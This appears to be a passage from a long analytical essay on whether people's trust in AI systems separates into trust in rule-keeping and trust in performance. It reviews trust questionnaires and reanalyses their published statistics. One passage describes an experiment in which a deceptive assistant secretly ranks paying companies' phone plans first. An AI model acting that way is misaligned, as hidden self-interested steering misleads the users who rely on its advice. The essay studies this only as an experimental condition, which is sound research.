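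Whether the company keeps its promises depends on what it expects to gain or lose by breaking them. Suppose it cares only about money, can make €30 by illegally selling one of her records, and will be fined €200 if the regulator finds out. If the chance of being caught is 0.2, the expected fine is €40, which is more than the gain, so the company complies. If the chance is 0.1, the expected fine is only €20, so it sells. The expected fine equals the gain when the chance is 30/200, or 0.15. A regulator that can't raise the chance above 0.1 could still make the company comply by setting the fine above €300.

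If the chance of being caught falls from 0.2 to 0.1, perhaps because a regulator has lost half its inspectors, the forms don't change. The shopkeeper has as much reason as before to trust the service's accuracy, but much less reason to trust it with her records.

Refusing a valid claim saves the company €300, so a €200 fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain. If a court would also order it to pay the claim, losing would cost €500, and honouring the contract would be cheaper only if the shopkeeper's chance of suing and winning were above 0.6. She always knows when the company has refused a claim, but she may not sue over €300. The difficulty with claims is therefore enforcement, whereas with the records the penalty is adequate but breaches are hard to detect. The same regulator could be effective against breaches involving the records and nearly useless against refused claims.

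### What the sums leave out

These calculations assume that everyone works out the odds and considers only the average gain or loss. The company's staff may instead follow a privacy procedure out of habit, and the shopkeeper may renew her contract every year without rereading it. She may also value the contract at more than €30 because it reduces her worst loss on a form from €400 to €100. But if one software fault spoiled thousands of customers' forms at once, even an honest company might be unable to pay them all.

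The calculation can include honour, at least in principle. When the chance of being caught is 0.1, the company's expected profit from selling a record is only €10, so a manager who would give up more than €10 to keep a clear conscience will comply. Interdependence theory allows for such payoffs, including the satisfaction of following a social norm. But it is hard to know how much the manager values a clear conscience, and a modeller who can choose that number after seeing what the manager did can explain any behaviour.

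People may also trust out of a sense of obligation. Razin and Feigh discuss experiments by David Dunning and colleagues in which people trusted strangers more than the payoffs justified. Their choices were closer to what they felt they should do than to what they wanted, partly because distrust would insult the other person's character. Razin and Feigh concede that if this kind of respect drives trust, trust in robots would need its own theory, but they think it more likely that trust works in much the same way for humans and robots. Their similar results for humans and machines support that view, although a payoff table gives people little reason to worry about insulting anyone.

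The model's most serious omission is probably that it doesn't account for ignorance. It describes when a selfish company would deserve the shopkeeper's trust, but not when she would give it. She is unlikely to know the size of the fine, and even the regulator may not know the chance of catching a breach. Her structural trust may rest on a vague sense that someone must be checking.

### When structural trust is warranted

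Structural trust is warranted when the user has good reason to expect the other side to follow the rules. An expectation without good reason can still come true by luck. If the shopkeeper relies on a regulator that catches one breach in ten, and the company's manager happens to be scrupulous, the shopkeeper's records are safe, but her reason for thinking so is a bad one, and she would still trust the company after the manager left.

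For a law to justify trust, it must be in force and cover the conduct in question, and someone must be able to detect a breach and impose a penalty greater than the gain. Otherwise, the user needs evidence that the company has another motive to behave well, such as a reputation it would be foolish to risk. The user also needs separate evidence for each rule, since a taxi licence that depends on safe driving may not protect passengers against misuse of cabin recordings.

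Two current cases show how easily people could overestimate their protection. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, among which the European Commission lists CV-sorting software. These duties have been postponed, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Other parts of the Act have been enforceable since August 2026, but a job applicant cannot yet rely on the high-risk rules to protect her. In the United States, six AI companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that calls for internal controls, external audits and board oversight. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump described it as morally binding,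 according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In the terms of the shopkeeper's example, the accord sets no fine, so any confidence in it has to rest on the companies' honour, their concern for their reputations or their fear of stricter laws later.

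Dependence can also produce trust without good grounds. Razin and Feigh's model implies that when the alternatives become very costly, people may trust the other party more than its conduct justifies. A shopkeeper whose records are all locked into one service has a motive to believe its contract is sound, because switching would be expensive.

A shopkeeper can also lose money by trusting too little. If the company would in fact honour every claim, the AI service is worth €80 per form, so a shopkeeper who doubts the contract and hires the agent, worth €70, loses €10 each time.

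A user may also treat good performance as evidence of good conduct. After a thousand correct forms, the shopkeeper might conclude that the company is well run and so must be careful with her records too. She has some reason to think so, because competent management may help with both, but the correct forms don't themselves show how the company handles her records. If many users reason this way, their answers about accuracy and rule-keeping will rise and fall together, as in Town B.

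## Scales for online shops, software and robots

Between 2003 and 2021, researchers built scales to measure trust in online shops, office software and robots. These scales provide the older evidence that people's answers about conduct separate from their answers about performance. They differ in what they count as the structural part of trust, so it matters which statements people rated.

### Feeling safe with an online bookshop

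Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, studied why customers return to an online shop. TAM, the technology acceptance model, explains people's use of a system by how useful and easy to use they find it. The researchers gave a questionnaire to 400 business students in the United States and analysed 213 responses from those who had bought books or CDs online. Each student rated the last such site they had bought from, which for 26 per cent was Amazon. The researchers chose books and CDs because buying them takes little trust. They reasoned that if trust mattered for these purchases, it should also matter for riskier ones.

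The statements about structural assurance all opened with "I feel safe conducting business with the online vendor because", followed by a reason. The final scale had three reasons:

- protection by the Better Business Bureau, an organisation that helps customers in disputes with businesses (loading .64)
- a free telephone number (.70)
- the vendor's guarantees (.89)

None of the items mentions a law, a court or a public regulator. The scale's composite reliability, a measure similar to Cronbach's alpha that allows for unequal loadings, was .77. In a pretest with 50 shoppers, its alpha was at least .88.

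A confirmatory factor analysis with eight factors fitted well (CFI .97, RMSEA .048). Besides structural assurance, the factors included trust in the vendor, the site's usefulness, its ease of use and situational normality. Gefen and colleagues then merged the factors two at a time and checked how much chi-squared, a measure of misfit between model and data, went up. An increase of about 16 would have been statistically significant. Merging structural assurance with trust in the vendor increased it by 169, and merging it with usefulness increased it by 214. (A footnote in the paper puts every such increase above 300, but the appendix shows smaller ones for all seven mergers that involve structural assurance.)

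Such tests rule out only a complete overlap, so the correlations are more informative. Structural assurance correlated at .49 with trust in the vendor, .21 with usefulness and .15 with ease of use. The average variance extracted, calculated from the loadings, is .56, more than twice the largest squared correlation (.24), so the scale passes the Fornell–Larcker test.

Structural assurance also correlated at only .15 with situational normality among these shoppers, although McKnight and Chervany treat the two as halves of institution-based trust. The figure is somewhat unreliable because only two statements on situational normality were left by then, but it gives little support to the idea that shoppers have a single attitude towards the setting of a purchase.

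Gefen and colleagues removed ill-fitting statements and then ran their tests on the same 213 responses, which can make factors look cleaner than they would in a new sample. They acknowledge this risk and report that the same relationships between factors were significant when they put the statements back. According to Razin and Feigh, Wang and Benbasat later repeated much of the survey with new users. The factors were again reliable, but many statements also loaded on factors they didn't belong to.

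Razin and Feigh also object that several of the original factors have too little "explained variance", between 44 and 62 per cent. This seems to be a misreading, because the figures match those Gefen and colleagues give for how well the factors predict one another, which has no bearing on whether a factor's own statements belong together.

A more serious problem is that the students rated different shops. A shop that publishes guarantees probably also has a telephone number, so answers about the two could correlate even if all the students had the same attitudes. The factor may therefore partly reflect differences between the shops' websites. A survey in which everyone rates the same system would not have this problem.

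### Honesty and competence in one factor

The bookshop study is fairly good evidence that shoppers' confidence in guarantees is separate from their opinion of a site's usefulness. But the questionnaire item closest to structural trust, in Razin and Feigh's sense, is a statement that the vendor is honest, and it belongs to a different factor.

That factor is trust in the vendor. Gefen and colleagues had defined trust as a combined belief in integrity, benevolence, ability and predictability, so they assigned statements about all four to this factor. Five statements remained after trimming: that the vendor is honest, cares about customers, is not opportunistic, is predictable and knows its market. Honesty loaded at .85 and knowledge of the market at .70.

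So a model that put honesty and competence in one factor fitted the data well. Shoppers may still have distinguished the two. The published comparisons only merge factors and never split one, so a model with separate factors for honesty and competence might have fitted better. But the study provides no evidence of a separate factor for rule-keeping, which structural trust would need.

Another set of statements was about the vendor having nothing to gain by being dishonest, not caring or lacking knowledge. Razin and Feigh class these "calculative" beliefs as a minimal form of affective trust. The statement about dishonesty would fit equally well under structural trust, which they define to include the other side's motives for complying. The calculative factor correlated at .13 with structural assurance. Shoppers who felt protected by guarantees were hardly more likely than others to think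 that the vendor had no reason to cheat them, which makes sense if protection and motive are separate.

Gefen and colleagues treated structural assurance as a cause of trust, not a part of it. In their model, it had the largest effect of the four sources of trust they focused on. Its standardised coefficient was .37, compared with .33 for situational normality and .18 for calculative beliefs, while familiarity had no significant direct effect. They collected all the answers at one time, so the direction of the effect comes from their theory rather than their data.

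### How much the wording could explain

Razin and Feigh mainly object that the statements within each factor of the bookshop scale share most of their words. The trust statements all start with "Based on my experience with the online vendor in the past", the calculative belief statements repeat "nothing to gain", and the structural assurance statements share the long opening about feeling safe. A student who generally feels safe shopping online might agree with all three structural assurance statements without considering the telephone number.

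Shared wording raises the correlations within a factor without doing the same for correlations between factors, which makes the factors look more distinct. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. As with Towns A and B, dividing the average correlation between two sets of statements by the average within them gives roughly the correlation between the factors. When the averages within the two sets differ, the divisor is their geometric mean:

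$$r_{\text{factors}} \approx \frac{\bar r_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\bar r_1 \, \bar r_2}}$$

Calculated from the published loadings, the average correlation is .547 among the structural assurance statements, .617 among the trust statements and .286 between the two sets. The formula then gives .286 / √(.547 × .617) = .49, as published. If similar wording added .20 to every correlation within a factor, the result without that effect would be .286 / √(.347 × .417) = .75.

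The table repeats the calculation for other amounts. Only the top row describes the actual data.

| Assumed effect of shared wording on each correlation within a factor | Structural assurance and trust in the vendor | Structural assurance and usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | .49 | .21 |
| .10 | .60 | .25 |
| .20 | .75 | .31 |
| .30 | about 1 | .40 |

An effect of .30 would make structural assurance and trust in the vendor indistinguishable. That estimate is probably too high, since it would account for more than half of the average correlation among the structural assurance statements. Even an effect of .10 or .20 would mean that the two are noticeably closer than they seem. Structural assurance remains much more distinct from usefulness, with a correlation of only .40 in the worst case. The wording objection therefore weakens the claim that structural assurance differs from a general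 good opinion of the vendor, but hardly weakens the claim that it differs from a good opinion of the product.

A general habit of agreeing with statements would instead make the factors look less distinct, because it raises correlations between factors as well as within them. Researchers could estimate the effect of wording directly by giving some respondents the same statements with the opening words removed or swapped.

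### Guarantees for software, but no integrity

It is odd to call a spreadsheet honest, so McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, adapted the usual trust beliefs about people to office software. They argue that people can trust a technology in the sense of depending on it, as a pilot in fog depends on radar, but that a technology has no will and makes no moral choices. Competence becomes functionality (the software has the features a task needs), benevolence becomes helpfulness (it has a good help menu, for example) and integrity becomes reliability (it runs consistently).

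The last substitution removes the belief that matters most for structural trust. A person's integrity includes keeping commitments and telling the truth, whereas software is reliable if it keeps working. In this scheme, a user who thinks that a program never crashes but that its maker breaks every promise counts as having high trust in the program, and the user's opinion of the maker is not recorded.

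The rewritten version still includes structural assurance, but defines it as the belief that success is likely because guarantees, contracts, support or other safeguards exist for the general type of technology. For someone using Microsoft Excel, that type is presumably spreadsheet software as a whole, whereas Gefen's shoppers had rated the safeguards of one shop.

*Trust in a specific technology* (McKnight, Carter and colleagues, 2011) presents the developed scale. Razin and Feigh report that McKnight's team tested it on 359 people, that every factor had an internal reliability above .8, and that average variance extracted ranged from .56 to .81. Statements loaded strongly on their own factors and not significantly on any others. Razin and Feigh consider this scale the strongest and most complete of the twelve influential questionnaires they examined closely.

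These results are better than the bookshop study's and also support the conclusion that confidence in safeguards is distinct from confidence in performance. They can't provide evidence of a factor for honesty or rule-keeping, because the researchers deliberately left those beliefs out.

Razin and Feigh also mention a successful retest by Tussyadiah and colleagues in 2020, with 625 people and almost identical correlations. But their summary of that study lists only functionality, reliability and helpfulness, with no structural factor. The retest therefore seems to have left out structural assurance and confirmed the rest of the scale.

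### Two traditions in robot research

Robot researchers took the concept of structural assurance from the work on shopping and software. Freude and colleagues used it in a 2019 survey of 303 people about "affective technology", which deals with users' emotions. Park used it in a 2020 survey of 406 people about service robots in tourism. Razin and Feigh judge both questionnaires sufficiently reliable and valid. Park's scale fits the pattern of the earlier studies because it has a separate factor for the robots' performance. Razin and Feigh call this scale promising but note that few researchers have reused it.

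Malle and Ullman instead ask about the robot's character, with subscales called "ethical" and "sincere" alongside "reliable" and "capable". Razin and Feigh assign the first two to structural trust and the last two to performance-based trust. Of these scales, Malle and Ullman's comes closest to Razin and Feigh's definition of structural trust, at least the part about norms and morals, but it doesn't cover structural assurance.

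The structural side has two subscales, "ethical" and "sincere". If people really distinguish an ethical robot from a sincere one, structural trust has at least two factors, unless a broader factor covers both. Razin and Feigh suggest that "ethical" might capture what people expect of the robot and "sincere" how confident they are in that expectation, much as someone can believe that a machine is right 80 per cent of the time without being sure of the figure. They admit that this distinction is less clear for structural trust than for performance.

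In their review, Razin and Feigh match other researchers' factors to their own terms. They put structural assurance from Gefen, McKnight, Freude and Park in the same column as Malle and Ullman's "ethical" and "sincere" and Komiak and Benbasat's "integrity". Komiak and Benbasat's scale has a separate factor for competence and was tested on only 100 people. Yet Razin and Feigh also say that structural trust is not structural assurance. If structural assurance measured the same belief as the factor that contained honesty in the bookshop study, the two should have correlated almost perfectly, but the published correlation was .49.

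There is good evidence that confidence in guarantees and similar safeguards is separate from confidence in performance. Another claim is that belief in a machine's or company's honesty is separate from belief in its competence. Evidence for one claim should not count as evidence for the other. Komiak and Benbasat's scale and Malle and Ullman's support the second claim, but Gefen and colleagues never tested it, and McKnight and colleagues deliberately left it out of their design.

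### What people mean by a machine's integrity

Scale items about a robot's character also work only if people read moral words in a moral sense. Jian and colleagues, whose twelve-item scale from 2000 is the most widely used in the field, examined how people relate words about trust. People linked "integrity" with "honor" when the words described people, but not when they described machines. Razin and Feigh suspect that a machine's integrity means something more like soundness, as it does for a bridge. The word analysis used only 30 students, but the suspicion is reasonable. Someone who agrees that a robot "has integrity" may only mean that it is well built.

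Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring trust*, found a related pattern in the language of trust questionnaires. They collected 626 statements from 46 questionnaires and represented each word by numbers calculated from large collections of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. On the resulting map, "honest" is close to "reliable", "competent" and "dependable", while "fair" and "secure" are in a different cluster.

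This map isn't based on respondents' ratings, so it can't show how many attitudes people have. But it is relevant to the wording objection. If similar words attract similar ratings, honesty and competence should be rated alike. If a scale that used single words instead of long repeated phrases still separated the two, that separation would be harder to attribute to wording than the one in the bookshop scale.

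Many researchers don't measure structural trust at all. Körber's 2018 questionnaire on trust in automation, for example, covers reliability and competence, how well users understand and can predict the system, familiarity, the general tendency to trust machines, and the intentions of developers, but not structural trust. Razin and Feigh describe this omission as its main limitation. By their count, about 25 experimental papers a year cite the questionnaire, more than any of the other eleven influential questionnaires, although only about one of the 173 experiments they reviewed used it.

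Körber comes closest to asking about the company in the part about developers' intentions, which Razin and Feigh classify as affective trust. That part had only two statements, and in an exploratory factor analysis they merged with those about understanding and predicting the system. Two statements are too few to form a stable factor, so this result doesn't show that people fail to separate the maker from the machine.

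### Driverless cars in a simulator

Razin and Feigh's own experiments concern people who share the road with driverless cars. In their 2019 simulator study, drivers expected human-driven and autonomous cars to obey the same laws, and familiarity affected trust in the cars' performance but not structural trust.

This evidence is useful because it doesn't come from factor analysis. If familiarity changes one belief and leaves another alone, they are probably different beliefs, even if the statements look similar. But researchers can miss an effect for other reasons. If nearly everyone already assumed that the cars would obey the law, for example, familiarity could not have strengthened that assumption much.

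Razin and Feigh's later study, *Hitting the Road* (2020), should be the most direct test of their idea. According to its abstract, they first used exploratory factor analysis to validate a trust scale for human–robot interaction, then tested an expanded model of trust in simulated driving. They argue that the added dimensions reveal significant biases in how drivers trust robots, which could be harmful when people and automated vehicles share the road.

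The abstract does not name the dimensions, list the statements or give a sample size, factor loadings or alpha. Razin and Feigh's later review cites the study when discussing how people judge whether another road user will follow laws and norms, so the study probably covered rule-following. But the abstract does not indicate that the scale covered laws, contracts and company reputation together, or that these formed a single factor. The review does not list the scale among reliable and validated questionnaires with several factors.

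Driving may be a poor setting for testing the broad version of the claim. A driver who meets an autonomous car at a junction wants to know whether it will give way. She has no contract with its maker and may not know who that is. A factor for obeying traffic rules would be a finding about structural trust, but researchers would learn little from it about confidence in guarantees or reputations.

### What became of reputation

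The bookshop study originally included reputation in a fourth statement about structural assurance, that the shopper felt safe because they had reached the shop through a well-known, reputable portal. This statement loaded at .72, higher than the one about the Better Business Bureau, so it fitted well enough with the others. Gefen and colleagues removed it during trimming, explaining that it dealt with a portal while the rest dealt with guarantees and procedures.

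Among these scales, that loading is the closest thing to evidence for a factor that combines reputation with guarantees. The evidence is weak because the statement shared the long opening about feeling safe and concerned the reputation of the portal, not the shop. The researchers also removed a statement about knowing the vendor from newspapers, magazines and advertisements. It loaded at only .49 on the familiarity factor, apparently because reading about a shop and having used it are different kinds of familiarity.

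Other researchers have kept reputation separate from the start. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals*, a study of how people come to trust a web business, treats structural assurance and advertising about the company's reputation as different influences on trust. Razin and Feigh, who class reputation as familiarity, note that few experiments have tested it separately.

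None of these scales is known to have produced a single factor covering laws, contracts and company reputation. A fair test would need at least three statements on each subject, all about the same company. The statements on a subject would need to begin differently, because shared wording could itself make the answers group together. The test would also need statements about the company's honesty and its product's performance, because people who like a company may agree with everything good said about it.

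## Recent scales for AI systems

The newest trust questionnaires, from 2025 and 2026, are mostly about chatbots. None of the six studies compared here found a separate factor for confidence in laws, regulators or the company behind the system. For most of the six, this is very weak evidence against structural trust being a separate attitude, because the researchers asked too few relevant questions.

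### Why a factor goes missing

A questionnaire can fail to produce a structural factor for different reasons:

- **Absent:** it has no structural items.
- **Too few:** it has one or two, which can't form a stable factor of their own.
- **Merged:** it has at least three, and people's answers to them follow their answers to other items so closely that the analysis puts them together.

A scale provides evidence against structural trust being a separate part of trust only when its structural trust items merge with other items into one factor. If the scale has too few of these items, or none, the lack of a separate factor reflects the choice of questions rather than how respondents trust.

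If the structural items merge with items about accuracy, people aren't separating structural from performance-based trust. If they merge with items about kindness, people aren't separating structural from affective trust, but they may still clearly distinguish both from performance-based trust.

Each study needs separate judgments on whether it measures confidence in outside safeguards and whether it measures belief in a system's honesty, because the two turned out to be distinct in the older scales. A questionnaire might have several items on honest conduct but none on laws or the provider.

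### An old scale, retested twice

Jian and colleagues treated the twelve items of their widely used scale, seven positive and five negative, as measuring a single attitude.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, compared one-factor and two-factor models of trust using ratings from 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a driverless car and a video of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other failed badly. (The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000.) The one-factor model fitted the ratings poorly (CFI .887, RMSEA .157). The two-factor model, which separated positive items from negative ones, fitted better (CFI .952, RMSEA .103), although its RMSEA was still well above the usual limit.

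McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, used written scenarios about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant and other applications. Their exploratory analysis, on 270 Americans, gave the same two factors, except that the item about being wary of the system loaded on both. They then compared two versions of the two-factor model on a new sample of 270. The version that counted wariness as distrust fitted better (CFI .96, RMSEA .09) than the one that counted it as trust (.94 and .11).

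Scharowski and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are probably different attitudes, partly because positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust. McGrath and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the second factor may just reflect the negative wording. Their caution seems right, because a general habit of giving high ratings would add a little to every correlation, and adding .12 to correlations of .29 and −.29 gives .41 and −.17.

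Whoever is right, the split doesn't separate conduct from performance. Integrity is in the same factor as reliability, and deception is in the same factor as harmful outcomes. No item concerns a law or a provider, and the honesty items in each factor are too few to form a separate group.

In the Scharowski data, "reliable" loads at .960 on the trust factor and "integrity" at .745, so the factor accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in answers about reliability but only 56 per cent for integrity. Some of the remaining 44 per cent could reflect a distinct belief about honesty, or confusion about what integrity means in a machine, but we can't tell which from a single item.

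The study's design also made the items correlate more strongly, because Scharowski and colleagues pooled the ratings of good and bad systems. Whether the system behaved well or badly accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in trust scores. Someone who has just watched a car fail to slow down for a pedestrian will probably rate it low on everything, including integrity.

### Dishonesty lowers ratings of reliability

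McGrath and colleagues also cut the Jian scale down to three items: confidence in the assistant, its reliability, and whether the user can trust it. Since none of these is about honesty, they suggest that performance matters most to users. This doesn't follow, because they chose items partly for their high correlation with the total score, a method that favours general statements over specific ones.

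Their later experiments suggest the opposite. In one, people read about an assistant that recommends phone plans. The honest version ranked the plans by quality, while the dishonest version put plans from paying companies at the top without saying so. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust on the three items was 5.30 for the honest assistant and 2.92 for the dishonest one. The gap was only slightly larger in a similar experiment that varied performance, where the averages were 5.22 for high performance and 2.66 for low.

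People who learn of dishonest conduct report much less trust even when no item asks about honesty. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dishonesty, because the dishonest assistant's customer also ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary. Still, if news of misconduct also lowers ratings of reliability, two beliefs with different causes could look like one in a survey.

### Integrity as discretion

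Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, took 63 items from existing questionnaires about trust in technology and in people, and added nine from interviews and focus groups. They gave the 72 items to 1,546 people, about half in China and half in the United States, and then tested a shorter version on another 1,426. The resulting Human–AI Trust Scale has 22 items and four factors: affective trust, competence trust, perceived risk, and "benevolence and integrity".

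Exploratory analysis had supported either four or five factors. Sun and colleagues chose four as the best compromise between fit, simplicity and ease of interpretation, and this model fitted the new sample well (CFI .956, RMSEA .055).

This looks like a structural factor that has merged with benevolence but remains separate from competence. The combined benevolence and integrity factor correlates with competence at .66, clearly below 1. The distinction passes the Fornell–Larcker test, but more narrowly than the article suggests. The article reports an average variance extracted of .589, but its published loadings give about .46, just above the squared correlation of .44.

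The five items in the factor tell a different story from its name. They ask whether the AI would:

- keep the user's concerns to itself
- want to listen
- refrain from criticising the user in front of others
- take the user's worries seriously
- avoid knowingly harming the user's organisation

Most of this is what people want from a loyal friend, and some of the items read like a questionnaire about friends (the AI is "he/she" in three of them). In Razin and Feigh's terms, it is largely affective trust. Only the item about confidentiality comes close to a rule that a company might keep or break. Sun and colleagues also included items about deception and underhand behaviour, but these ended up under perceived risk, next to items about harm.

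Sun and colleagues say that their four factors partly reflect institutional trust, and they cite McKnight's work on software. But none of the 22 items mentions a law, a guarantee, a regulator or a provider. They discarded 50 items while developing the scale, so we can't tell from the final version whether confidence in institutions would have formed a factor. The scale also has only two items on honesty, which is too few, and both are negative.

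### The same chatbot with an American or a Chinese label

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) provide a stronger case of merging in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They tested whether people resist arguments from an AI system they believe is foreign. In April 2026, 403 American adults read about a new chatbot. Half read that an American company had developed "DiscoveryAI", and half that a Chinese company had developed "ZhengheAI". Participants rated their trust in the chatbot, then debated it for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Both chatbots were really GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's starting position.

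The trust questionnaire was an eleven-item scale by Choung and colleagues, covering benevolence, integrity and competence. They had combined benevolence and integrity into "human-like trust" and called competence "functionality trust". Liu and colleagues compared this two-factor model with one that kept all three separate. The fit was almost identical, with a CFI of .955 for two factors and .957 for three, and an RMSEA of .106 and .107.

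In the three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, far too highly to pass the Fornell–Larcker test. Pieters and colleagues propose a more lenient test, but each scale would still need a reliability above .93 to pass it. Liu and colleagues sensibly dropped the third factor. Two of the benevolence items had nearly the same meaning, and the two-factor model fitted well once it allowed for this (CFI .978, RMSEA .076).

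Integrity and benevolence do merge here, which is evidence against separating them, but not against separating integrity from competence. Liu and colleagues compared a two-factor model with a three-factor model but not with a one-factor model, so their factor analysis provides little evidence of how distinct human-like trust and functionality trust are.

In the experiment, people who thought the chatbot was Chinese scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on human-like trust (d = 0.26, p = .009). Functionality trust hardly differed (p = .976), and a Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by about twenty to one. This suggests that the two are separate attitudes, since a label that lowered one should otherwise have lowered the other.

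The label described the developer and not the software, which is especially relevant to structural trust. People apparently used the company's nationality to judge the chatbot's intentions but not its abilities. However, the functionality ratings may have stayed level because both introductions praised the model as state-of-the-art and people rated it before trying it. A drop in human-like trust also does not show whether people doubted the company's honesty, its goodwill towards Americans or the laws it operates under.

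The lower trust did not make people harder to persuade. The average attitude moved towards the chatbot's position, from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference. Among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more functionality trust changed their minds more (standardised coefficient .24), while those with more human-like trust changed theirs less (−.28). This pattern comes from one of four small groups and could easily be chance. If it is real, it would be another sign that the two kinds of trust are different.

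### Honest, or only accurate?

For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 items: three each on competence, benevolence, social and emotional skill, and transparency, and two on integrity. They surveyed 934 people, using 455 for the exploratory analysis and 479 for the confirmatory one. The integrity items grouped with the competence items.

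The two integrity items loaded mainly on the same factor as competence, at .585 and .424. Lai and colleagues removed them, together with two benevolence items that had done the same. The ten remaining items form three factors:

- instrumental trust, about capability and stable performance
- relational trust, about care, warmth and social skill
- transparency-grounded trust, about explanations and sources

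A three-factor model fitted far better than a one-factor model, with a CFI of .967 against .767 and an RMSEA of .071 against .179. This is the clearest evidence against a one-factor model in any of the six studies, and shows that people don't simply rate an AI system the same on everything.

The transparency factor is less convincing than it looks. All three of its items say that the respondent *would* trust generative AI more if it explained itself or gave its sources, so even someone who deeply distrusts a chatbot could agree with them. The items also share a long opening that none of the others has. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional wording may have led people to answer differently.

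The results for the integrity items don't prove that people fail to distinguish honesty from competence. Two items are too few to test this, and their subject, truthfulness and not deceiving people, was a poor choice because users usually can't tell whether a chatbot that gives a false answer made a mistake or misled them on purpose. A system that always gets its facts right will also look honest. Items about keeping commitments, such as deleting a conversation when the company has promised to, would separate the two beliefs better.

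Lai and colleagues deliberately left items on institutions out of their questionnaire. They had interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school, who brought up privacy, copyright and the responsibility of platforms. One interviewee distrusted generative AI in general because companies had trained it on artists' work without permission. Lai and colleagues recognised that such concerns can affect trust in the system, but treated them as conditions surrounding trust.

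That definition is defensible, and McKnight and his colleagues made a similar distinction when they separated beliefs about software from structural assurance. But under it, the survey can't show whether these concerns form a factor. The concerns weren't marginal to the public. Lai and colleagues also classified about 150,000 posts on the social effects of AI from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and 12 per cent of them discussed governance and regulation.

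### Obeying the law as one of eight virtues

The best evidence against structural trust being separate from other parts of trust comes from a scale called PT-LLM-8. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues wrote one item for each of the eight dimensions in a technical framework for evaluating language models. They replaced the "machine ethics" dimension with compliance with laws and regulations, because they thought respondents could judge compliance more reliably.

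In 2025, 752 people in the United Kingdom gave ratings from 0 to 10 to the language model they used most. Each item began "I trust my primary LLM will" and ended with an expectation, such as giving accurate information, handling personal data securely, being fair, or complying with the law.

The eight items formed a single dimension. In the exploratory half of the sample, the first factor accounted for 64 per cent of the variance, far more than any other. A one-factor model fitted the other half tolerably (CFI .96, RMSEA .09), though its degrees of freedom imply that it included three extra links between pairs of items. Cronbach's alpha for the full scale was .90. The item on legal compliance had one of the highest loadings (.74), almost the same as the item on accuracy (.75).

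With only one item on law, the scale could never have produced a factor for law. But the items on data, fairness and legal compliance make three on rule-keeping, broadly understood, and the published correlations allow a rough test of whether they hang together. On average, these three correlate with one another at .59. The two items most clearly about performance, on accuracy and on coping with different topics, correlate at .61. Between the two groups the average is also .59. The formula from the bookshop example then gives

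$$r_{\text{factors}} \approx \frac{.59}{\sqrt{.59 \times .61}} \approx .98.$$

That value is closer to 1 than in the invented Town B. People's answers about rule-keeping correlate as strongly with their answers about performance as they do with each other.

All eight items share one opening, which could make the factors look more alike than the separate openings in the bookshop study would. But even if the shared opening had added .30 to every correlation, removing that amount would still leave an estimate of .96. The high estimate doesn't depend on how fairness is grouped either, since it rises to about 1 if fairness counts as performance on the ground that biased answers are bad answers.

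The items themselves give better reasons for caution. The item on law concerns whether the model's *responses* comply with the law, and it correlates most strongly (.62) with the item on avoiding harmful content. Many people probably read it as being about whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, which has little to do with whether its maker obeys the law. Of the three items, only the one on personal data clearly concerns what happens out of users' sight.

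Yankouskaya and colleagues also included only people who used their main model almost daily or relied on it significantly, which would exclude anyone who had given up on a chatbot because of its maker's conduct. Because participants rated whichever model they used most, some of the agreement between items may come from differences between products, as with the different online shops.

People gave an average rating of 7.9 for performing well across topics but 5.9 for handling data securely, the lowest of the eight items. This is consistent with the single factor, because factor analysis measures whether people who rate one item highly also tend to rate the others highly, regardless of each item's average.

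### One attitude or a shared background

A single strong factor may also mean that people's general liking for a system affects all their answers, even though they hold more specific beliefs about it. Mancini, Moroney and Howieson (2025), in *A general factor for trust?*, raise this question beyond AI, asking whether the dimensions in the many multi-part trust questionnaires are statistically distinguishable, both when people rate institutions and when they rate other people.

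Researchers can examine this with a bifactor model, in which every item loads on both a general factor and a factor for its own group. The general factor accounts for what all the items share. A separate score for rule-keeping is useful only if the items on rule-keeping still correlate after that, which would mean people have a specific belief about rule-keeping as well as an overall opinion.

Comparing a one-factor model with a two-factor model doesn't show whether there is a general factor, because two moderately correlated factors could both reflect one. McGrath and colleagues make the same point about the Jian scale, where trust and distrust might both belong to a broader attitude. A bifactor model can include a general factor, but it needs several items in each group. In PT-LLM-8, the estimate of .98 suggests that little specific to rule-keeping would remain after accounting for the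 general factor.

### Which results count

The table gives both verdicts for each study. CFI is the fit index that the most studies have in common.

| Study | People analysed | Factors kept, and fit against rivals (CFI) | Laws, regulators or provider | Honest or lawful conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 1,485 | Two (.952); one (.887) | Absent | Too few |
| McGrath and colleagues | 270 + 270 | Two (.96); two with wariness moved (.94) | Absent | Too few |
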